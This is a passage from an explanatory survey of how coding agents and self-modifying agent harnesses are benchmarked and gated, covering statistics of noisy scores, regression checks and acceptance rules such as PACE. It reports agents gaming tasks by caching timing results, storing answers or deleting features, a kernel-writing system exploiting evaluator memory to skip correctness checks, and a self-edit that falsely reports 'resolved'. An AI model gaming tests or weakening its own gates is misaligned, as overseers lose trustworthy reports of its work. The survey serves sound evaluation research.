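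Faster code is worthless if it gives wrong results, so each benchmark also has to detect broken patches. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the share of patches that failed the projects' tests ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45% for GPT-5 Mini. Some agents also tried to save results from one timing run and reuse them in the next, so the researchers added checks that reject this.

GSO's tests were not enough on their own. The prompt in Epoch AI's *GSO* tells agents to keep the code functionally equivalent and not to optimise only for the given inputs. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, found that 18% of attempts passed the correctness tests while gaming the task, for example by storing answers or deleting features. The 95% speed threshold filters out most of these, but 1–5% of attempts still get through, according to the post. GSO now has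 a language model compare each successful patch with the expert's, and reports an adjusted score.

*EvoCodeBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed on 100 short programming problems from the website LeetCode, in five languages. It counted running time and memory only for programs that passed all the hidden tests, and compared both with those of human submissions. This prevents wrong programs from getting credit for speed, but the averages for different agents then cover different problems. In C++, DeepSeek V3.2 solved only 11 problems, yet its solutions were faster than 73% of human ones on average. GPT-5.2 solved 90 and averaged 72%.

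When Gemini 3 Flash was allowed up to three rounds of revision on its own C++ programs, the number of problems it solved rose from 84 to 99, and the average running time fell from 266 to 143 milliseconds. The second average includes at least 15 problems that the first leaves out, so the drop does not show how much faster any given program became. Timing both versions on the problems that both solve would show this.

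### AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to the company's 2025 report, researchers first compared it with the existing rule in a simulator, then tried it on recent workloads that the search had not used. After deployment, measurements across the data centres matched the simulator's results. On average, the new rule recovers unused capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's computing resources. If repeated runs had a spread of 5%, detecting a difference that small would take 800 runs of each version, so a quick benchmark could easily have missed it.

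AlphaEvolve also found better ways to divide the large matrix multiplications used in training Google's Gemini models. This made the operation 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the operation took roughly 5% of training time. How a program divides a multiplication affects its speed but not the result, so the search had little opportunity to gain speed by changing the result. The researchers also kept half of the matrix sizes out of the search and used them to test the method it found.

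In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes programs, called kernels, for Nvidia's chips. The company reported that the kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than the standard PyTorch library. Outside users soon reran the published kernels and found that one with a claimed speed-up of about 150-fold was around three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let kernels avoid the correctness check.

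This kind of fault can arise when the kernel and the evaluator share memory. Suppose the evaluator computes the right answer, releases the memory that holds it, and then runs the kernel. A kernel that does nothing may receive the same block of memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. It then passes the check and takes almost no time, however often the evaluator repeats the measurement. Overwriting the output memory before each run, or computing the right answer in a separate process, would expose the kernel.

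AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had to pass a second measurement in working data centres, independent of the search's evaluator. Sakana published its results before anyone had run such a check. A 100-fold gain over a library that experts had tuned for years was a reason to suspect the evaluator. Outsiders could find the fault because Sakana had released its kernels, whereas the evidence for AlphaEvolve's savings comes from Google's own measurements.

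## Testing a change to the agent itself

Testing and timing the code do not show whether a change to an agent's harness has improved the agent. One release of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from Alibaba, rewrote the agent's search tools and changed how it presents tool output to the model. The release passed every automated check and solved the same share of benchmark tasks as the previous release, but it used about 52% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for.

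A behavioural regression is a drop in how well or how cheaply an agent does its tasks although its code passes its functional tests. Let $J(A)$ be an agent's average score over the tasks it will meet, and $K(A)$ its average cost per task. If the functional tests pass, a change from $A$ to $A'$ is a behavioural regression when

$$J(A') < J(A), \quad \text{or} \quad K(A') > K(A) \text{ with no gain in } J.$$

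If a change raises both the score and the cost, somebody has to decide whether the gain is worth it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers only the score, and counts a change as worth adopting if it raises the expected reward on users' tasks with the model held fixed.

A fair comparison runs the old and new agents with the same model, on the same unseen tasks and with the same budget. If the model changes too, it may have caused the difference in scores. If the agent has already seen the tasks, the change may suit only those tasks. A larger budget can raise the score by itself, because more attempts solve more tasks. Zhou and colleagues ask for much the same controls.

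*Self-Harness* (2026) applies several of them to a model that edits its own harness. The model, the evaluator and the benchmark procedure stay fixed, and an edit must not lower the pass rate on either the tasks that guided it or a held-out set. The paper adds that riskier changes would need stricter checks. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, argue that validation must continue after a change is adopted because the tasks change over time.

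### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Users often blame the model when a coding agent gets worse after an update. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the harness's contribution to such declines across 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, all run with the same model. The researchers, at Queen's University in Canada, hosted the model (Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct) themselves so that no provider could update it. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

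The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. Token use rose clearly, from an average of 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The paper's summary describes this 70% increase as nearly double.

The researchers found two likely causes. The text that the harness sends at the start of a task had grown by 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. The harness resends the whole conversation to the model at each turn, so the number of tokens used for the history grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. By that estimate, 18% more turns increase those tokens by about 39%. The two causes therefore explain only part of the 70% increase, and longer tool outputs or a few very long attempts may explain the rest. Failed attempts used 2.7 times as many tokens as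 successful ones.

Qwen Code has more than 300 unit tests, as well as integration and end-to-end tests. Every change that the researchers linked to a degradation had passed the project's automated checks. None of these checks runs the agent on benchmark tasks or limits its token use, probably because such runs are expensive.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also divided the harness into ten components and named two as the riskiest: the layer that translates requests and replies between the harness and the model, and the component that decides what text the model sees. This is plausible, since both directly affect the model's input, but the statistical evidence is weak. Ten components, nine measures of change and three outcomes allow up to 270 correlations in each of the paper's two analyses. About 13 of 270 would fall below the usual 5% significance threshold by chance alone, and the paper lists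 five in one analysis and six in the other.

Developers published these releases, which were not self-modifications, after ordinary code review, and no gate compared their benchmark scores. The study shows how a harness can drift when the automated checks test only its functions. It covers one harness and one fairly small model, and a stronger model might perform better with a longer prompt.

### What 50 tasks can detect

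The harness may have improved even though the trend was not significant. The correlation between release order and the share of tasks solved was 0.21, but with 35 releases, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.51.

Comparing two individual releases is harder. The two attempts at a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. If an attempt at task $t$ succeeds with probability $p_t$, two attempts disagree with probability $2p_t(1-p_t)$, which is twice the variance of a single attempt. The average variance is therefore about $0.123/2 \approx 0.062$. Each release made 100 attempts, so chance gives its score a standard error of

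$$\sqrt{0.062/100} \approx 2.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

and gives the difference between two releases a standard error of 3.5 points. A difference has to exceed about 7 points to be significant, and a true difference has to be about 10 points for the test to catch it 80% of the time. Catching a difference of 2 points that often would take about 2,400 attempts by each release.

Repeating the same 50 tasks would also not show whether a gain carries over to other tasks. Still, the gap between the best and worst of the 35 releases was 16 points, which is larger than chance would usually produce. It would typically be about 10 points if all the releases were equally good. Some releases were probably better than others, but the data do not reliably show which. The paper gives two different scores for one release, 27% and 32.5%.

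### Nightly runs

Some developers do run their agents on benchmark tasks routinely. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Explyt tests its coding assistant every night. The published version of the benchmark has 16 scenarios, each played with two simulated users, one neutral and one mildly hostile. Automatic checks examine the results, and language models review the full record of each session. The system compares the new version of the assistant with an earlier "anchor" version and notifies the maintainers if the new one seems worse.

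Individual passes and failures are too unstable for this comparison. When the researchers ran one unchanged agent five times, 15 of the 32 sessions passed every time, one never passed, and 16 gave mixed results. Based on the counts, about four sessions would pass in one run and fail in the next, even with no change to the agent. A gate that treated each of these failures as a regression would reject nearly every change. The average was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a quality index from 0 to 100.

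Averages can hide faults. In one weekly run, one of the two versions of the agent crashed when two tool calls ran at the same time, but its final answer looked almost normal. A model found the crash when it reviewed the session record. The crashed version did better than the other on four of the five kinds of behaviour reviewed, so its overall score could easily have hidden the crash.

### Small losses that add up

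*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, reports a longer decline under an automated gate. In this system, Claude Opus 4.6 reads another agent's logs and edits that agent's harness. The gate rejects an edit if any previously solved task now fails, and counts a task as solved if at least one of two attempts succeeds. On 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, an agent running GPT-5.4 reached 73.8% in the fourth round of edits but fell to 49.5% by the fifteenth.

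The paper's explanation is that the gate missed small losses of reliability. A second attempt hides them, as rerunning a flaky test does. If the agent's chance of solving a task falls from 95% to 80% per attempt, the task still passes the gate 96% of the time. Several such losses can accumulate before the task fails visibly. By the end, the agent solved about 25 fewer tasks than at its peak. Comparing the agent's results with those of the fourth-round harness would have exposed the decline, and the system could have restored that harness.

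In another run, on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, the system added a reminder to the agent's prompt in each of five successive rounds. The success rate rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7%. A sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7% because the rules now conflicted. Unit tests would not catch this, since the reminders are sentences rather than code.

The decline on GAIA disappeared when the system kept several harnesses and sent each task to the one that had previously done best on it. This version finished at 87.4%. But HarnessX had no held-out tasks, so some of that score may come from choosing the best harness for each known task.

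### Judging an agent by its descendants

In a self-modifying agent, a change can also affect the quality of later changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to select agents with high benchmark scores as parents, on the assumption that good coders are also good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's score only weakly predicts the success of its descendants.

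Their system instead judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent together with all its descendants. If $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ count an agent's solved and failed tasks, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} n_+(a')}{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \left(n_+(a') + n_-(a')\right)}.$$

CMP stands for "clade metaproductivity". Suppose one agent solves 30 of 60 tasks and its three children solve 24 each. Its clade, which includes the agent and its children, has solved 102 of 240, or 42.5%. Another agent solves only 24, but its three children solve 33 each, so its clade does better, with 123 of 240, or about 51%.

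To choose a parent, the system draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that is plausible given its clade's results, and picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so its agent is still picked occasionally.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates evaluation from expansion (creating new agents). The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent on a batch of tasks straight away, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine decides at each step whether to create an agent or test an existing one on one more task. After $N$ evaluations it may have about $N^{0.6}$ agents, so 800 evaluations allow about 55. If each agent were tested on 60 tasks, 800 evaluations would cover only 13 agents. Most of the testing goes to agents that are doing well, and an agent that fails its first few tasks gets few more.

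To compare the predictors, Wang and colleagues correlated each with the best score among an agent's descendants. For the clade estimate, they left out the agent's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant, since including them would have made the test circular. SICA, the third system in the comparison, always modifies the best agent found so far. The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more evaluations:

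| Predictor | 60 SWE-bench tasks, weighted | 60 SWE-bench tasks, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own score, in SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade estimate did better in every column, but its unweighted lead on SWE-bench is small. Each system's correlations also come from its own collection of agents, so the comparison is not exact.

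All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. With a limit of 800 evaluations, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 34 tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and SICA's 30. Differences of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used much less computing time, 517 allocated CPU-hours compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both ran 800 evaluations, so the difference came largely from scheduling, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new job as soon as a processor is free.

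A longer run gives better evidence that the agents improved. With 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the starting agent solved 34.8% and the final agent solved 40.1%, a gain about two-thirds as large.

Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing exactly how successful a clade will be would be enough to make the Gödel machine's decisions. The result assumes, among other things, that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent's score matters. The real system has only an average of past results, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

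### Changes that break the loop

Some changes damage the agent's ability to edit, test or stop, which it needs in every later round. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards any new agent that can no longer edit code, and this filter removed nearly half of the new agents.

SICA's run on the 60 SWE-bench tasks shows that an agent can solve tasks well and still be unable to improve itself. After 360 evaluations, its self-modification step repeatedly sent the model more text than it could accept at once. SICA made no further changes, although its best agent solved half the tasks. The paper does not trace the error to a particular edit. One possible cause is the agent's access to the whole history of earlier versions, which grows with every round. Ordinary benchmark tasks do not include that history, so they would not reveal the fault.

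Wang and colleagues also print a self-edit that passed all 29 of its unit tests. Twenty-two of them test the shell tool and the file editor, and the agent wrote the other seven as part of the edit. None of the tests runs the agent's main program, and the edit removed the lines in that program that save the finished patch to a file. The edit also added an error-repair function that returns "resolved" after only listing the repairs it would attempt. This was the first attempt in its round, so the agent may have corrected it later. The paper prints the edit to show its unusual file format and does not discuss these faults.

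One check that takes little compute would be to make each new version complete one full round before the gate accepts it. The new version would make a small, known edit to a copy of its own code, run the tests, save the patch and exit within a time limit. Software that the agent cannot edit should run this check and enforce the limit, because a faulty agent may not stop by itself. The limit must also give good agents enough time to finish. Wang and colleagues first allowed one hour per run, then raised the limit to five hours for the longer experiment to avoid eliminating strong but slow agents.

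### Agents that rewrite their improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failed task into a request for a change, and the agents cannot edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which solves tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent's initial prompt is little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

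A task score does not show whether such a program has become better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the improvement procedure separately. They freeze a meta agent $M$, give it a starting task agent $A$, and let it produce up to $k$ new task agents. They select the best of these, $A^*$, on validation tasks and compare it with $A$ on held-out test tasks:

$$\text{imp@}k = \text{test score}(A^*) - \text{test score}(A).$$

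They first ran hyperagents on two kinds of task, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved parts of the resulting programs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and measured the gain after 50 rounds:

| Part carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain in test score | 95% confidence interval |
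| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that the improvement procedure itself had improved. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the original task agent scored zero for not answering in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning the format. In a separate test with 200 rounds and editable meta agents, programs carried over from the earlier tasks reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. The earlier experience sped up progress but did not clearly lead to a better final agent.

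Some of the evolved procedures included checks for regressions. One hyperagent added code to record scores across versions and kept written notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, it recorded that a new version accepted 94% of the papers and was 52% accurate, down from 61% two versions earlier. It attributed this to an over-correction in the previous change.

The system tests new programs in stages, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and the test tasks stay hidden until the final evaluation. In the main experiments, hyperagents cannot edit the evaluation or the rule that selects parents. Zhang and colleagues say this restriction makes the experiments safer and more stable but limits how far the system can modify itself. They also report preliminary work on letting agents change the selection rule.

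Measuring imp@50 requires generating and testing up to 50 new agents, compared with 80 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's entire run. Zhang and colleagues repeated each measurement five times. It is practical for a gate to check whether each new version still solves its tasks, but checking whether it has become better at improving agents takes almost as much computation as a full run of self-improvement.

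## False acceptances from noisy, reused scores

An agent's benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. If an agent can solve a share $p$ of all the tasks it might meet, and a benchmark contains a random sample of $n$ of them, the score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of a score is 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200, the two larger test sizes in the Darwin Gödel Machine. On 60 tasks, an agent with this success rate has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring either 43% or lower or 57% or higher.

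The error calculated earlier for Qwen Code was smaller because it covered only the variation between attempts at the same 50 tasks. A gate used to predict performance on other tasks must also allow for error from the choice of benchmark tasks. Running both agents on the same tasks removes much of this error, but not all of it, since a change may happen to suit those tasks.

### The best of many equal candidates

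Suppose an agent produces 16 new versions, all exactly as good as itself, and each attempts its own random sample of 60 tasks. The highest of 16 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard errors above the true value. If every version's true success rate is 50%, the best score will therefore average about 61%, and a gate that compares this score with 50% will usually accept a change that brings no improvement. If all 16 versions attempt the same tasks, they share some of their errors, and the best score exceeds 50% by less on average.

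Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate its size when the candidates do differ. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of their true quality and $e$ that of their individual measurement errors. With $K$ candidates, the best-scoring one leads the average by

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16). Only a share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of this lead is real. With $s = 3$ points, $e = 4$ points and 16 candidates, the winner appears to be 8.9 points better than the average candidate but is really 3.2 points better.

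### Using the same tasks again

Most self-modifying agents use the same tasks in every round, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a program guesses the answers to 60 yes-or-no questions. In each round it changes a different answer and keeps the change if its score rises. Because each new score shows whether the change was right, the program has all 60 answers right after 60 rounds without ever seeing an answer key. It would still get only about half of any new questions right.

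A researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset, choosing each based on earlier results, will find effects that aren't there. An agent that tests hundreds of edits on one benchmark has the same problem, which is known as adaptive data analysis. Two papers from 2015, one by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues and one by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, are standard references on it.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection questions. They also scored the results on 600 held-out questions. The final selection score was higher than the held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

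The loops also overstated their gains when the starting instruction was already good. In one experiment, the loop started from an instruction that the model had improved earlier. The two tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC) and sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77):

| Task | Questions used for selection | Gain on those questions | Gain on held-out questions |
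| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

These averages come from only four runs each, but four further runs confirmed that the larger set overstates gains much less.

A small reserve of unused questions is enough to correct the average bias. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the 16-question loop used for selection, and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still about as large as a typical gain. The questions stop being a useful check once the loop uses them to decide what to keep.

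### Selection in agent loops

Agents add another source of noise because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied seven methods for improving agents automatically. Two of the methods evolve written instructions, and the researchers re-evaluated every version these two produced in 32 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The original runs had tested each version once on each of 18 selection tasks, and the researchers tested it eight times on each.

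The loops' own scores showed the agents improving by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but re-evaluating them on the same tasks showed changes of between −3.2 and +0.4 points. The apparent gains therefore came from lucky attempts, not from improvements that failed to carry over to new tasks.

Zeng and colleagues then tested selection separately on 100 candidate instructions. A selector given one attempt per task picked the better of two candidates 49.7% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Language models given the full record of each attempt did no better.

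Selection could also fail because the pool contains no good candidates. Zeng and colleagues argue against this explanation, partly because the best of 100 instructions in another pool beat the average by 8.3 points over 160 attempts. That figure is weak evidence, since the winner's curse alone could produce a lead of up to about 10 points among 100 equal candidates with 160 attempts each. Their comparison with simulated candidates of equal quality is stronger evidence. Choosing the best instruction for each task separately gave 3.3 to 3.4 points more than luck would explain, so the pool contained some real improvements.

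Noisy scores also favour changes with large effects, and the largest effects may come from flaws in the grading. When Zeng and colleagues repaired such flaws in several benchmarks, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points.

Comparisons between whole methods have the same weakness. In 171 published results that the researchers surveyed, the new method led its closest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a true difference of that size on Terminal-Bench 80% of the time would take about 23 independent runs of each method. Only six of the 171 results were averages of more than one run.

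### PACE: betting on each comparison

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a gate that accepts a change only after enough evidence has built up. It treats the comparison as a series of bets that the new version is better:

1. Start with a wealth of $E = 1$.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same task.
3. If both succeed or both fail, go on to the next task.
4. If only one succeeds, the two results form a discordant pair. Set $w = 1$ if the new version succeeded and $w = 0$ if the old one did, and multiply $E$ by $1 + \lambda(2w - 1)$.
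5. Accept the change as soon as $E \ge 1/\alpha$. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

Here $\lambda$ is the share of wealth staked on each bet and $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false acceptance. With the paper's settings, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the gate accepts the new version once the wealth reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, because $1.5^8 = 25.6$ while $1.5^7 = 17.1$. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins.

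If the new version is no better than the old one, it wins at most half of the discordant pairs. Each bet then multiplies the wealth by at most $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$ on average, so the average wealth never rises above 1. Suppose the wealth reaches 20 with probability $q$, and the gate stops betting when it does. Those cases alone contribute at least $20q$ to the average, so $20q \le 1$ and $q \le 5\%$. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however many tasks the gate runs and whenever it checks the wealth, whereas an ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking and stops at the first good result.

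The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. An agent that proposes 100 useless changes could have up to five of them accepted on average. If each change independently had a 5% chance of being accepted, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be over 99%.

Even the limit for a single candidate depends on conditions that most loops violate. Hu and Tang point out that the limit no longer holds if the gate tests the best of several candidates on the tasks used to select it, or reuses tasks across generations. The bets are fair only if earlier results on those tasks did not help to choose the candidate.

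### What the PACE experiments found

ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A separate model proposed edits to their prompts, and the gate compared versions on 40 school-level mathematics problems. Another 120 problems served only to check the accepted changes.

In one experiment, no substantial improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the score, accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these were false acceptances, meaning the changes did not raise accuracy on the 120 problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run, but so did a simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems, so the result is stronger evidence for statistical testing in general than for PACE's use of betting.

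In another experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction whose removal greatly improved the model. PACE made that change and no others, while 30–42% of the greedy rule's acceptances were false. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules ended with the same gain of 57 points, but PACE produced a cleaner prompt and used about 18% fewer evaluations.

These experiments are limited because a single author ran them, only on small models and prompt edits, with three to five runs per setting. The gains PACE detected were also far larger than most harness edits could bring. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them, while greedy acceptance captured all 18 but made more false acceptances.

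Hu and Tang's results also suggest caution about strict gates. They tried three other rules in complete runs: a paired significance test, a threshold based on earlier pilot runs, and a rule that picks a candidate on half of the questions and confirms it on the other half. None reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 questions on TREC, the significance test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind greedy acceptance for the two models, because it rejected most real improvements. Greedy acceptance may also become stricter by accident, since a version that was accepted because of a lucky score is hard for later candidates to beat on the same questions.

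### The cost of certifying a small gain

Suppose 70% of discordant pairs favour the new version. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

$$0.7\ln 1.5 + 0.3\ln 0.5 \approx 0.076$$

per discordant pair. It has to reach $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes about 40 discordant pairs. If one task in ten produces a discordant pair, that means about 400 tasks. The new version wins on 7% of them and loses on 3%, so its gain is 4 points.

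Running a new agent on 60 tasks costs the Darwin Gödel Machine about $350, so running one on 400 tasks would cost about $2,300. Testing all of its roughly 41 working agents on 400 tasks would cost over $95,000, more than four times the cost of the whole run. With the Darwin Gödel Machine's usual 60 tasks, only about six pairs would be discordant, so PACE could not accept a candidate even if it won them all.

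Smaller gains are much more expensive:

| True gain | Discordant pairs that favour the new version | Typical number of tasks, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Typical number of tasks, best choice of $\lambda$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 points | 90% | 100 | 80 |
| 4 points | 70% | 400 | 360 |
| 2 points | 60% | Rejected more often than not | 1,500 |
| 1 point | 55% | Usually rejected | 6,000 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the wealth tends to shrink when the new version wins fewer than 63% of the discordant pairs. PACE therefore has less than a 50% chance of ever accepting the 2-point gain, no matter how many tasks it can use. A smaller bet solves this, but the best bet size depends on how large the gain is, which nobody knows beforehand.

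Assuming one discordant task in ten is also optimistic. In the Qwen Code study, two attempts by the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. If a real gain of 4 points raises the disagreement rate to 14%, the new version wins on 9% of tasks and loses on 5%. PACE then needs about 1,600 tasks with $\lambda = 0.5$, or about 500 with the best value of $\lambda$.

### An error budget for the whole run

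A gate can limit the risk over a whole run by dividing a fixed error budget among its decisions. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, do this in their Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests. If the total budget is $\delta$ and the run has $B$ rounds, round $t$ gets

$$\delta_t = \frac{\delta}{t\,H_B}, \qquad H_B = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1B.$$

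The error probabilities allowed in each round add up to $\delta$, so the chance of accepting any harmful change in the whole run is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 10\%$ and ten rounds, the first round may use 3.4% and the last 0.34%. A variant uses this allowance only on candidates that pass a quick first screening, which leaves more for them.

The simplest version of the gate runs $n$ paired comparisons whose differences lie between $a$ and $b$, and accepts if

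$$\hat\mu - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_t)}{2n}} > 0,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average measured gain. This rule assumes that the comparisons are independent, that $a$ and $b$ are known, and that the evaluation itself does not change. It is expensive for agents because it ignores the fact that most tasks end in a tie. For a measured gain of 4 points on pass-or-fail tasks, it needs about 3,700 tasks at an error level of 5% and about 7,100 at the last round's 0.34%.

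Wu and colleagues also offer a betting version, which carries wealth from one candidate to the next. This weakens the guarantee, because wealth gained on a good candidate can help a bad one pass. Starting each candidate with a wealth of 1 and its own share of the budget would avoid this.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the system adjusted training settings, mostly for image classifiers. On one dataset, it accepted one of ten proposals, a gain of 5.5 points that it confirmed by training both versions with 30 random seeds. On another, the gate rejected a proposal that looked 2.9 points better in the first screening but turned out to be 4.0 points worse. They did not test the method on language-model agents, where a fresh benchmark test requires new tasks rather than just a new random seed.

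### A margin and a limit on what can change

The two-gate rule in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) can reuse one set of validation tasks any number of times. The first gate requires the new version's error rate on these tasks to fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. The second requires the new version to belong to a family of programs fixed before anyone looked at the validation results.

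The family must be small enough, relative to the number of tasks, that the measured error rate of every program in it is probably within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate. The difference between two measured rates is then off by at most $2\varepsilon$, so each accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$. Since this holds for all programs in the family at once, it does not matter how the agent searches among them. If an agent starts with an error rate of 50% and $\tau$ is 1 point, the gate can accept at most 50 changes.

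The price depends on the size of the family. For a finite family of $M$ programs, a standard bound gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1.5$ points and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound requires about 24,000 validation tasks to choose among 1,000 ready-made harnesses. If the agent may write any prompt of 1,000 characters, with 8 bits per character, there are $2^{8000}$ possible prompts and the bound requires about 12 million tasks. This is a worst-case figure. Far fewer tasks might be enough in practice, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

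| | PACE | Statistical Gödel Machine | Two-gate rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee | Limits the chance of accepting any one candidate that is no better | Limits the chance of accepting any harmful change during the run | With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$ |
| Main assumptions | Earlier results on the test tasks did not help to choose the candidate | Independent comparisons with known limits and a stable evaluation | Independent tasks from an unchanging source, and a family of programs fixed in advance |

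Wang and colleagues add that the two-gate rule works only if the agent cannot weaken the gate. The other two rules need the same protection.

*Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents*, a proposal for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, combines these ideas in three stages. An edit must pass a statistical test on protected held-out tasks, stay within a budget for added capacity, and satisfy checks specific to the scientific field. In streams of 200 proposed edits, harmful ones made up 6.1% of the accepted edits under naive repeated testing and 0.008% under the proposal's statistical test. The comparison does not show how many good edits that test rejected, which is the main drawback of a strict rule.

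### Whether an archive makes strict gates unnecessary

Evolutionary systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can recover from a false acceptance because, as Zhou and colleagues note, the search can continue from an earlier design in the archive. On this view, a false acceptance wastes little more than the evaluations run on it and its descendants, while a strict acceptance rule would discard weak agents that might lead to strong ones.

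There is good evidence that noisy selection can still produce large gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% is far too large for sampling error to explain, and its best agent also improved on a benchmark not used in selection. GEPA, a system that evolves prompts and can return to earlier ones, gained about 19 points of held-out accuracy on TREC in Hu and Tang's experiments. It gained about as much with 16 validation questions as with 256, although the smaller set made the gain look about twice as large as it was.

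However, a system that keeps an archive still can't be sure which of its agents are good. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent whose score on 60 tasks is one standard error too high is almost twice as likely to become a parent as an equally good agent whose score is one standard error too low. In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues also keep every archived agent eligible to become a parent, but they favour those that score above the average of the three best, and the highest scores are the most likely to be inflated.

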